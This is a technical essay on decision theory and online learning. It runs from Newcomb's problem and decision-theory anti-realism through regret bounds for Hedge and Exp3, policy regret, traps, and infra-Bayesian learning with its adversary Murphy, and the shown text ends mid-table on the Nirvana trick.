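The author of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is probably no fact of the matter about which decision theory is best. It seems obvious that the better theory is the one that leads to better outcomes for the agent. But the post lists eight ways to make this precise, and they don't all favour the same theory. Three of them illustrate the point:

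- Suppose a miracle overrides the agent's nature at the moment of choice, after the predictor in Newcomb's problem has filled the boxes. Causal decision theory does better, because taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.
- Suppose we compare actual people according to what they choose. Evidential decision theory does better, almost by definition, because people who take one box are usually richer.
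- Suppose we ask which theory a programmer should build into an agent. The answer can depend on whether the environment punishes agents for being programmed in a certain way.

The author therefore compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene. Once people say exactly what they want from a decision theory, nothing is left to debate.

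The post also warns against relying on intuition in these cases. Its example is a "Floating Decision Theory" that tells people who fall off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than hitting the ground, but nobody can choose it, so this advice doesn't count in the theory's favour. According to the post, Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, since we are supposed to treat the choice as free while assuming that the predictor already knows what it will be. A commenter replies that a decision theory only has to handle the options people actually have, and that someone who could float should.

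Other commenters argue that some decision theories are better than others. One compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry, when people had various practical ways of thinking about materials and might have thought that none was best. Chemistry turned out to be far more accurate and useful than all of them. Another points out that computer scientists can prove which models of computation are equivalent and which are more powerful, and decision theorists might likewise find that some theories are simply better than others. A third replies that "simply better" still requires a criterion, which is what the anti-realist was asking for.

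Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the anti-realist's argument. Causal theorists often defend taking both boxes by saying it dominates taking one, meaning it is better whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every theory has its own method for working out what would happen if the agent chose differently, and therefore its own notion of dominance. They conclude that dominance can't settle which theory is right, and prefer to compare how much agents earn.

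But Schwarz shows that earnings are not a neutral test either. If both boxes are transparent and an agent can see the million dollars, taking both boxes earns more than taking one. Functional decision theory does better only if we count its followers' greater chance of finding the million there. An engineer who wants an agent to earn as much as possible over its lifetime would count this. Schwarz thinks a better test is to compare results across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them, and he believes selfish causal theorists generally do better on that test. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

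The anti-realist seems to be right that much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what counts as success, but that doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. If an engineer knows which problems an agent will face, and how often, there is a correct answer to which of two theories will earn the agent more. Skalse's problems show why the engineer needs this information. Even if everyone agrees to judge theories by their followers' earnings, XDT beats YDT if DP(YDT) comes up more often than DP(XDT), and loses if it comes up less often.

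## When can an agent guarantee good performance against an adversary?

No agent does best in every environment, but an agent can guarantee a good result relative to a fixed set of alternatives. In the guessing game, an adversary can make any deterministic agent wrong in all T rounds, and every agent makes T/2 mistakes on average when the bits are random. So no agent can guarantee few mistakes, but some can guarantee low regret, which means making only slightly more mistakes than the best alternative in the set.

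### Following the best expert

Learning theorists call the members of the comparison set experts, even if they have no knowledge of the problem. Suppose there are two experts, "always 0" and "always 1". Over T rounds, the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes, but the adversary can force a deterministic agent to make T. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) states that if the best expert makes L mistakes, no deterministic agent can guarantee fewer than 2L.

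A deterministic agent can get close to 2L with the weighted majority algorithm. The agent gives each of N experts a weight of 1 and guesses the bit with more total weight behind it. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong bit, so the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε/2 or more. But an expert with L mistakes still has a weight of (1 − ε)^L, and the total can't fall below that. It follows that the agent makes at most

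2(1 + ε)L + (2 ln N)/ε

mistakes. If the better of two experts is wrong 100 times, the best choice of ε gives a bound of about 233. An agent that instead follows one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, halves both terms and expects at most 117 mistakes.

Deterministic agents do even worse when they have more than two options. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers an agent that chooses among K actions, each with a loss of 0 or 1 in a given round. The adversary can assign a loss of 1 to the action it knows the agent will choose and 0 to the others. Over T rounds, the agent's total loss is T, while the best single action has a total loss of at most T/K. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses 1,000 and could have lost 100 or less.

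### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is a randomized algorithm for any number of experts whose losses in each round lie between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

- Give each of the N experts a weight of 1.
- In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
- After seeing every expert's loss, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss).

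The learning rate η is a positive number that controls how quickly the agent lowers the weights of experts that do badly. In the guessing game with η = 0.0745, each mistake cuts an expert's weight by about 7%. If seven of the first ten bits are 1s, "always 0" has made seven mistakes and "always 1" has made three, so the agent guesses 1 next with probability 57%.

The proof of Hedge's regret bound again tracks the total weight. If the agent picks expert i with probability p(i) in some round, and that expert's loss is ℓ(i), then the agent's expected loss in the round is a = Σ p(i)ℓ(i).

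- The round multiplies the total weight by Σ p(i)e^(−ηℓ(i)).
- Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1, implies that this factor is at most e^(−ηa + η²/8).
- The total weight starts at N. After T rounds it is therefore at most N × e^(−ηA + η²T/8), where A is the agent's total expected loss.
- The total is also at least the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL) if that expert's total loss is L.
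- So e^(−ηL) ≤ N × e^(−ηA + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives A − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

Expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

Textbooks often prove a looser bound first. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives √(2T ln N), which is twice the tighter bound of √(T ln N / 2), and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise. Orabona's version gives the tighter bound if we subtract 1/2 from every loss, which doesn't affect regret.

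For 1,000 rounds and two experts, the bound is √(500 × 0.693), or about 18.6 extra mistakes. On a sequence of a thousand 1s, Hedge makes about 10 expected mistakes, while guessing by fair coin flips gives an expected 500. Adding experts raises the bound slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N, the number of experts. The bound is 59 for a thousand experts and 83 for a million.

No algorithm could do much better. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin for each of 1,000 bits. Every agent will average 500 mistakes. But the numbers of 0s and 1s will usually differ a little, so the better of the two experts will average about 487.4. Every agent's regret therefore averages about 12.6 over all sequences, so it must be at least that large on some sequence. For larger sets of experts, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* reports that √(T ln N) is the best possible growth rate for regret.

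The proof requires the adversary to set the losses without seeing the agent's current random draw, so that Σ p(i)ℓ(i) is the agent's expected loss in each round. If the adversary sees which expert the agent has picked and outputs the bit that makes this expert wrong, the agent loses 1 in every round. The steps about the weights are still valid, so the total of Σ p(i)ℓ(i) over all rounds is still at most 18.6 more than the best expert's loss, but this total no longer equals the agent's expected number of mistakes.

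### How much is the guarantee worth?

If the better expert is wrong 500 times in 1,000 rounds, the guarantee allows about 519 expected mistakes, while an agent that tossed a coin would make 500 on average. The guarantee is better than tossing a coin only if the better expert makes fewer than about 481 mistakes.

The sequence 1010..., on which the majority predictor is wrong in every round, is an example. Both experts are wrong 500 times. Hedge makes about 509 mistakes on average, which is far better than the majority predictor's 1,000 but slightly worse than random guessing. A person would soon notice the pattern, but neither expert can follow it.

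Adding an "alternate" expert to the set fixes this, because the best expert then makes no mistakes on this sequence. The bound for three experts is 23.4, so Hedge will make at most about 23 mistakes in expectation.

An agent can't avoid the problem by adding every possible expert. With one expert for each of the 2^1000 possible sequences, one of them will never be wrong, but the regret bound rises to 589, which is worse than guessing. So the guarantee is useful only if a reasonably small set contains an expert that does well. Hedge makes no assumption about how the environment produces the bits, but whoever chooses the experts still has to guess which patterns might occur.

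### Seeing only the chosen action's loss

In the guessing game, the environment's bit reveals how every expert did. But a driver who picks one of several routes to work learns only how long that route took. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The driver can't use Hedge directly, because Hedge requires the loss of every option.

The Exp3 algorithm replaces the missing losses with estimates. It divides the chosen action's loss by the probability of choosing that action, and estimates 0 for every other action. Suppose an action has a loss of 1 and the agent chooses it with probability 0.1. The estimate will be 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1, the true loss. The agent then updates the weights as in Hedge, using the estimates in place of the true losses.

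The estimates are noisy, so the guarantee is weaker than Hedge's. Orabona proves a regret bound of √(2NT ln N) for N actions over T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 rounds, this is about 53 for two actions and 215 for ten, compared with 34 for Hedge with ten experts.

A bandit agent also has to keep trying actions that have done badly, in case they improve. Exp3 does this without a separate rule. An action's estimated loss stays the same while the agent isn't choosing it, so its probability rises again as the other actions' losses grow. Orabona also analyses an algorithm that does have a separate rule, which is to pick a random action in a fixed share of rounds. His bound for it grows as T^(3/4), much faster than √T.

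Another update rule achieves the best possible order of regret, √(NT). But constants matter in practice, since even with the best learning rate, Orabona's bound for this rule is lower than his bound for Exp3 only with at least 55 actions.

### An opponent who never forgives

Ordinary regret can mislead when the adversary reacts to the agent's actions, and policy regret corrects this by taking the reactions into account.

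To make the difference precise, write the loss in round t as f_t(x₁, ..., x_t), a function of all the agent's actions so far. Suppose the agent plays X₁, X₂ and so on, and we compare it with always playing y. Ordinary regret compares the agent's loss in round t with

f_t(X₁, ..., X_{t−1}, y),

which is the loss from switching to y in that round alone. Policy regret compares it with

f_t(y, ..., y),

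the loss if the agent had played y from the start. As Arora and colleagues point out, the ordinary benchmark describes a peculiar situation, in which the adversary reacts to the agent's real actions while the agent secretly plays something else.

An agent can even exploit this benchmark by learning only to make its competitors look bad, as Arora and colleagues remark. Suppose that after some action, the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. An agent that repeats this action loses 1 in almost every round. Ordinary regret evaluates the alternatives on those same losses, so they do just as badly in those rounds and the agent's regret stays close to constant.

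Policy regret removes this loophole, but no agent can keep it low against every adaptive adversary. The proof uses an opponent who punishes one early move for ever:

- Let y be the action that the agent is most likely to choose in the first round, and p the probability that it does so.
- The first round costs nothing.
- If the agent began with y, every action costs 1 in every later round. If it began with anything else, no action ever costs anything.

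The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing some other action would have led to zero loss. With two actions, p is at least 1/2, so the policy regret over 1,000 rounds is at least about 500. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round. Learning can't help, because the only choice that matters comes before the agent has observed anything.

An adversary can defeat a particular algorithm without continuing to punish it for past actions. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that runs its own copy of Exp3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would choose it. They report that Exp3 ends up choosing all actions equally often and loses a constant amount per round. If an agent stuck to any single action, its average loss would shrink towards zero.

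### Opponents with limited memory

Low policy regret is possible if the adversary has limited memory. Arora and colleagues call an adversary m-memory-bounded if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. For example, a fee for switching actions has m = 1, because it depends only on whether the current action differs from the last one.

Their method is to hold each action for a block of τ rounds. An ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3 picks the action at the start of the block and receives the block's average loss at the end, as if the block were a single round. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

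τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by the length of a block. The second term arises because the adversary still remembers the previous block during the first m rounds of a new one, which can add up to m to the regret per block. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first.

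For Exp3, the best block length gives policy regret that grows as T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, the blocks should last about 47 rounds, and the policy regret is at most about 43,000, or 4% of the rounds. But over 1,000 rounds, the bound is more than 400, or 40% of the rounds, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

To make low policy regret possible, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits the size of the adversary's reactions instead of its memory. The adversary may remember everything, as long as the total effect of the past on the losses grows no faster than √T. This limit excludes the opponent who never forgives, whose reactions total about T. It can also exclude a switching fee, which satisfies the memory limit but may change the losses sharply from one round to the next.

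*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies games played in episodes, where the adversary reacts to the policies the agent used in the last m episodes. If the agent keeps the same policy for m episodes, the adversary's response stops changing. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, evaluated against the response it would have provoked.

### Reciprocity in repeated games

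In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping ordinary regret low leads agents towards a bad outcome. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If the players repeat the game and both keep their ordinary regret low, they end up defecting nearly all the time.

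Now suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. They always cooperate and earn 0.6 per round. But their ordinary regret grows linearly, because it is calculated as if a player could have defected in every round while the other kept cooperating, when the other would have defected in return. Liu and colleagues define a form of policy regret that takes this response into account, under which two players who always use tit-for-tat have low regret.

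*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* compares the agent only with constant actions. Liu and colleagues set a harder target by allowing the comparison policy to respond to the history and change over time. They prove that no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T unless the comparison policy changes slowly and both that policy and the opponents have imperfect recall.

Limiting everyone's memory to the last m rounds isn't enough to guarantee good performance, even if m is 1. The last round includes the opponent's own move, which can carry information about earlier rounds. For example, an opponent who defects whenever either player defected in the previous round will punish a single defection forever, because its own defection in each round makes it defect in the next. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by defining memory in terms of the agent's actions alone.

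Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last n rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(n+1)), where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 1/2 and n = 9, the two probabilities differ by at most about 0.1%.

They show that this condition, together with a slowly changing comparison policy, is enough if the agent has an oracle for solving hard optimization problems. Their more practical algorithms need stronger assumptions. One controls a weaker form of regret, which considers changing the agent's policy in only one round at a time. For two players, it requires γ to be at most 1/8, so the agent can't raise the probability of an opponent's action by a factor of more than 8/7, for example from 50% to 57%. This guarantee doesn't cover tit-for-tat, which switches from certain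 cooperation to certain defection after a single move. Another algorithm controls the full regret but requires the opponents to change their policies slowly. The theory can now explain why tit-for-tat is a good policy, but it offers much less help to an agent that has to learn how to deal with a strongly reactive opponent.

### Traps

The opponent who never forgives creates a trap, but traps can also defeat an agent that has no adversary and knows that only two environments are possible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple example. In both environments, the agent's first move sends it permanently to heaven, where it loses nothing, or to hell, where it loses 1 in every round.

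| First move | Loss per round in environment 1 | Loss per round in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

Here regret means the agent's loss minus the lowest loss any policy could achieve in the same environment. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected regret per round is 1 − p in environment 1 and p in environment 2. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. More rounds don't lower this bound, because the agent discovers which environment it is in only after its one important choice.

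Prior probabilities don't solve the problem either. An agent that gives environment 1 a 90% probability will choose A and expect to lose 0.1 per round on average. This average never shrinks, and the agent loses everything if it is in environment 2.

A hypothesis class is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes regret per round approach zero in every environment in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. The heaven-and-hell pair is not learnable, and neither is any class that contains both environments.

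Dividing the agent's life into independent episodes can restore learnability. If the game restarts every 100 rounds, the agent can choose A in the first episode and switch to B if A leads to hell. At worst it loses one episode, which is 0.1% of its life if there are 1,000 episodes.

The agent can then handle even an adversary that may swap heaven and hell before each episode. It can treat "always start with A" and "always start with B" as two experts and use Hedge to choose between them. As long as the adversary can't see the current random draw, over 1,000 episodes the agent expects to spend at most 18.6 more episodes in hell than the better expert would.

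*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that, without restarts, a class of environments with finitely many states is always learnable if some policy in each environment can take the agent from any state to any other with probability 1. This holds even if the agent observes the states only partly. Bandit problems in which each action has a fixed distribution of losses are a simple case, because actions have no lasting effects. The agent can play the action with the lowest average loss so far and try the others less and less often.

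Suppose hell has a door that opens with a probability of 1% each time the agent pushes it. A wrong first move then loses the agent about 100 rounds on average, which hardly matters if it lives for a million. But learnability puts no limit on how long learning takes. If the door opened with a probability of one in a million, the pair would still be learnable, but an agent that lived for 1,000 rounds would almost certainly never leave hell.

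Like the door, an adversary's limited memory helps an agent by letting it recover from its mistakes. Arora and colleagues draw this comparison, citing a proof by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter that agents can eventually learn environments that allow rapid recovery. Many real environments don't allow recovery. Death is the most obvious trap, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says that what an agent should do when there might be traps is a big open question.

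## How does worst-case reasoning define what an agent should do?

The guarantees in the previous section assess a proposed policy. An agent can also use worst-case reasoning to choose what to do. Under maximin, it picks the option whose worst outcome is best, but this rule often doesn't help because almost any option could end in disaster. A later version takes the worst case over probability distributions instead of outcomes, and infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning based on that version.

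### Maximin over sets of probabilities

Suppose an agent can pull one of two arms, each of which pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Arm B succeeds with probability 0.5. Arm A succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, but the agent has no idea where. Ordinary maximin can't choose between the arms, since either might pay 0. The newer rule ranks each arm by its lowest expected payoff across all the probabilities the agent considers possible. That is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent pulls B.

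Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule of maximizing worst-case expected payoff from axioms about preferences. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes such axioms as natural. The agent's set of probability distributions is usually convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures to the set never changes the agent's choice, because a mixture's expected payoff can't be lower than that of its worst component.

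Other rules favour A. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 values A at 0.65. Minimax regret also favours A, because A falls short of B by at most 0.1, while B can fall short of A by 0.4.

The case for caution is stronger when somebody can exploit the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a predictor called Omega who can ask either of two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The agent can decline to bet, or it can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong.

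Bob, a Bayesian, has a single probability distribution over the true answers and over which question Omega will ask. Whatever that distribution is, he gives one of the two answers to the question he hears at least an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But Omega can predict the true answers and Bob's bets, so it asks a question that Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = 47.5 cents on average. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, although in a single round Bob loses only on average.

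Ingrid, who follows infra-Bayesianism, considers every way Omega might choose the question. For any plan she has for answering, one of these ways loses her 47.5 cents on average, so she declines the bet. As in the adversarial offer, this assumes she can't randomize. If she could toss a coin that Omega couldn't foresee, betting at random would earn her 5 cents on average however Omega chose, and she would bet under the same rule.

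### Failures outside the hypothesis class

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a response to two problems: the true environment may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider, and it may be able to simulate the agent.

In standard learning theory, each hypothesis completely describes an environment. Gelb argues that no agent can have a complete and accurate hypothesis about the real world, because the world contains the agent and is far more complex than it. The realistic case is therefore non-realizable, meaning that the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, and a guarantee that covers only those hypotheses may not apply.

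Some of the resulting failures are easy to produce. In one of Gelb's examples, a predictor assumes it is watching tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads so far. If heads and tails alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the predictor ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up. The next run is then twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

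A post by Matolcsi, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, shows that a policy can meet the usual standard for learning and still fail completely on a simple sequence. In the post's example, action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X. The agent's hypothesis class contains every bandit environment, in which each action produces observations with fixed probabilities. The policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0101... and switches permanently to X once they deviate.

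If the observations are fair coin tosses, the pattern soon breaks, and the policy plays Y only twice on average. No bandit environment makes it play Y more than about 2.2 times on average. Over a long life, the resulting regret is negligible, so the policy learns the whole class. But in an environment that does produce 0101..., it plays Y forever. Adding a little noise to the environment wouldn't prevent this, since a similar policy could tolerate occasional departures from the pattern.

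A wider class prevents this failure but allows others. Suppose the class contains every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. One of these produces 0101..., so a policy that learns the class must do well there. But the policy can still fail on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 at every position divisible by a perfect square above 1 (4, 8, 9, 12 and so on). Under every hypothesis in the class, this sequence is vanishingly unlikely to continue for long, so failing on it adds almost nothing to the policy's regret.

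Matolcsi concedes that these policies are contrived and that there may be no reason for a real learning algorithm to have such a flaw. Still, the policies show that low regret within a class guarantees nothing outside it. The regularity of the sequences also matters, because a real environment is very unlikely to match a flaw that appears only on one random string but might well produce a simple pattern that the agent's hypotheses don't cover.

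The problem remains even if the agent chooses the best policy for a given prior, rather than any policy with low regret. In another of Matolcsi's examples, playing Y still brings a loss of 1, each observation of a 1 brings a loss of 10, and nothing the agent does affects the observations. The observations spell out a Morse code message that promises the agent 1,000 rounds of 0s if it plays Y until round 1,000. When the promise fails, a new message promises 10,000 rounds of 0s for playing Y until round 10,000, and so on. If the agent's prior gives a fairly high probability to such promises being true, and hardly any to other explanations of the messages, the agent keeps playing Y for about 18% of its expected lifetime, although none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

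### Laws and Murphy

Hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism are laws, which constrain the environment without describing it completely. For example, a law could include "the stove burns anyone who touches it" without specifying the weather. The simplest kind of law is an infra-bandit, which assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. In each round, the imaginary adversary Murphy picks a distribution from the set for the agent's action, and the observation is a random draw from that distribution. In more general laws, the environment has hidden states, and Murphy picks the distribution of the next state.

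Murphy knows the agent's whole policy and wants to maximize its loss over its whole life. He may therefore hold back for a while in order to teach the agent a false lesson and do more harm later. If L is the agent's average loss per round, the expected loss of a policy π under a law Λ is

E(π, Λ) = the largest expected value of L that Murphy can cause while obeying Λ.

Regret under the law compares this with the best that any policy could guarantee:

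R(π, Λ) = E(π, Λ) − min E(π′, Λ), where the minimum is over all policies π′.

An ordinary environment is a law that leaves Murphy no choice, and in that case both definitions reduce to the standard ones. A learnable class is defined as before, with laws in place of environments. Traps are still as much of a problem, because the heaven-and-hell environments are also laws.

The agent has a prior over laws and picks the policy with the lowest prior-weighted average of E(π, Λ). So it averages over laws and assumes the worst only within each one. Suppose it gives 90% probability to a law under which arm A's success probability is between 0.6 and 0.9, and 10% to a law under which that probability could be anything. In a single round, A is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, so the agent prefers it to arm B, which is worth 0.5. If the agent instead combined the two laws into one large set without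 giving them probabilities, A would be worth 0 and the agent would pick B.

Learning also requires a rule for updating a set of distributions. The obvious rule, updating each distribution separately by Bayes' rule and then assuming the worst, can make an agent abandon its own plan. For example, suppose a set contains two distributions, P and Q. An alarm rings with probability 50% under P and 1% under Q. If it doesn't ring, the agent gets 1. If it rings, the agent chooses between option a, which yields 1 under P and 0 under Q, and option b, which yields 0.5 under both.

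| Plan if the alarm rings | Expected payoff under P | Expected payoff under Q | Worst case before the alarm | Worst case after it, with separate updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Option b | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to choose a, but switches to b when the alarm rings because updating each distribution separately discards the fact that Q made the alarm very unlikely. The infra-Bayesian rule also keeps, for each distribution, the probability it gave to what happened and the expected payoff from what might have happened instead. The calculation after the alarm is then the same as the one before it, so the agent sticks to its plan.

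*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements this rule in an agent for simple one-step problems. When given a single distribution instead of a set, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

### Learning against Murphy

Any class of infra-bandits is learnable, however Murphy plays. Matolcsi's proof uses the same policy as for ordinary bandits. The agent plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them.

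- Let v be the lowest loss per round that any action can guarantee under the true law, and let a be an action that guarantees it.
- Whenever the agent plays a, its expected loss is at most v, whichever distribution Murphy picks. By the law of large numbers, the average loss from a will eventually be at most slightly above v.
- If another action's average loss rises above that of a, the agent stops favouring it. So the actions it favours can't have an average loss much above v in the long run.
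- Murphy can hold every policy to a loss of at least v, so the regret per round approaches zero.

The two arms show why Murphy can't gain by deceiving the agent. Suppose he lets arm A succeed 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds, then permanently lowers its success rate to 40%. Ignoring luck and exploration, the agent will stay with A until its average success rate falls to 50%, which takes another 4,000 rounds. By then it has had 900 + 1,600 = 2,500 successes in 5,000 rounds, exactly what B would have given it. An agent that noticed the change at once would have done better, but the law guarantees only 0.5 per round.

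According to Matolcsi, Kosoy also proved that laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. More recent papers are about how fast an agent can learn. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define regret over T rounds as T times the best reward per round that the true law guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward. They don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight, because earlier work showed that this kind of regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

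The algorithm forms its beliefs by imitating a prediction market, then looks for actions that either earn a good reward or help to distinguish between the laws. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but together they determine which classes of laws allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1, where T is the number of episodes. For games with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is lower once T is large enough. Ignoring constants as well, this happens after roughly 20 episodes with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and after about a billion with 100 states and 10 actions.

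Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation a learner needs, but Kosoy and Pathak do for a special case. In that case, actions and outcomes are points in space, and the unknown law is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. Their learner's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem.

A simpler version has regret of order T^(2/3). For each action, the learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it thinks Murphy can produce. It repeats the action with the best worst case for a block of rounds, and if the average outcome over the block falls outside that action's set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. The learner may never learn the whole law, but this does no harm because Murphy never produces the outcomes it hasn't learned about.

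Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them probably doesn't exist. The exact equations seem to matter for learning quickly. In a toy model of Kosoy's where the law sets only a minimum reward for each action, the number of trials the agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### How far laws repair the failures

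If the hypothesis class includes a law that places no constraints on Murphy, a learner can no longer have the first flaw, playing Y whenever the observations follow the pattern 0101.... Under this law, Murphy would produce that pattern and make the agent lose 1 per round. Always playing X would lose nothing, so the flawed policy has high regret.

The flaw can return if the agent also incurs losses from its observations. Suppose, as in the Morse code example, that the agent loses 10 each time it observes a 1. If Murphy is unconstrained, he will produce only 1s, and the agent will lose 10 per round. To exploit the flaw, he would have to show a 0 every second round, and the agent would lose an average of only 6 per round, 5 from the 1s and 1 from the flaw. So the flaw doesn't increase the policy's regret under this law. Under infra-bandit laws that limit the probability of a 1, the pattern soon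 breaks. The agent can therefore learn every infra-bandit and still lose 6 per round in a real environment that produces 0101..., when it could have lost 5.

More detailed laws help. Matolcsi considers an agent that plays Y whenever the observations follow the square-free sequence, and a law under which every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0, while Murphy chooses the rest. About 60.8% of numbers are square-free, so with the same losses as before, the agent loses 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per round from the square-free sequence and the mistake together. The table compares this with the loss Murphy could cause under different laws by producing every 1 he is allowed.

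| Law | Loss per round if Murphy produces every permitted 1 | Loss per round if he exploits the flaw | Does low regret rule out the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy is free | 10 | 7.08 | No |
| 0s at multiples of 4 | 7.5 | 7.08 | No |
| 0s at multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 7.08 | Yes |

The third law doesn't describe the sequence completely, but it explains enough of the 0s that exploiting the flaw is worthwhile for Murphy. In this example, a guarantee rules out a mistake if the loss from the mistake is greater than the good luck that the law leaves unexplained. This improves on standard theory, which has no hypotheses that predict only some of the bits. Matolcsi thinks the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning is that a fairly small class of laws could approximate every environment an agent is likely to meet, but doubts that anyone can make "likely to meet" precise enough for a theorem.

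The guarantee fails when no law explains enough of the good luck. Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. The agent values these events more than an unburned hand, and under every law it knows, Murphy would have prevented them. Because the agent's hypotheses rule out this situation, low regret doesn't limit what it does there, and it may touch the stove.

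One proposed solution is to add laws such as "everything unrelated to the stove causes an average loss of at most c per round", for many values of c. Then good luck would suggest a low value of c instead of confusing the agent. But it is hard to specify the period to average over. If it is a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer good and bad spells will violate every such law. If it is the agent's whole life, the laws would have to depend on how long the agent expects to live, and the class might no longer be learnable. For example, one law might be that the stove can burn the agent only n times, where n is half the number of rounds in its expected life, and will turn things to gold after that. To test this law, the agent would have to spend half its life burning its hand.

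Kosoy replied that an agent that learns has to explore, and that the first people to experiment with chemicals may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent had already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee. Kosoy then argued that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. She also suggested a stricter standard, under which the agent's policy must approach one that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the law. She soon found that this standard was flawed, because two laws can both be true of an environment even though no single policy is optimal under both.

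Kosoy is probably right that sensible algorithms would leave the stove alone. But the theory was meant to prove such things about agents in environments they can't fully model, and low regret under every law doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave the stove alone. Choosing the best policy for a prior over laws doesn't guarantee it either, since a suitable prior can make an infra-Bayesian agent believe the false promises in Morse code too.

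### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesianism also gives an unusual argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Murphy knows the agent's policy, so he can act as the predictor. But if nothing constrains his predictions, he will always predict that the agent will take both boxes and leave the opaque box empty. The agent then gets nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, so it takes both.

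The Nirvana trick changes the payoffs to prevent this. If Murphy's prediction is wrong, the agent goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never makes a wrong prediction.

| Choice | Murphy predicts one box | Murphy predicts both boxes | Worst payoff without the trick | Worst payoff with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
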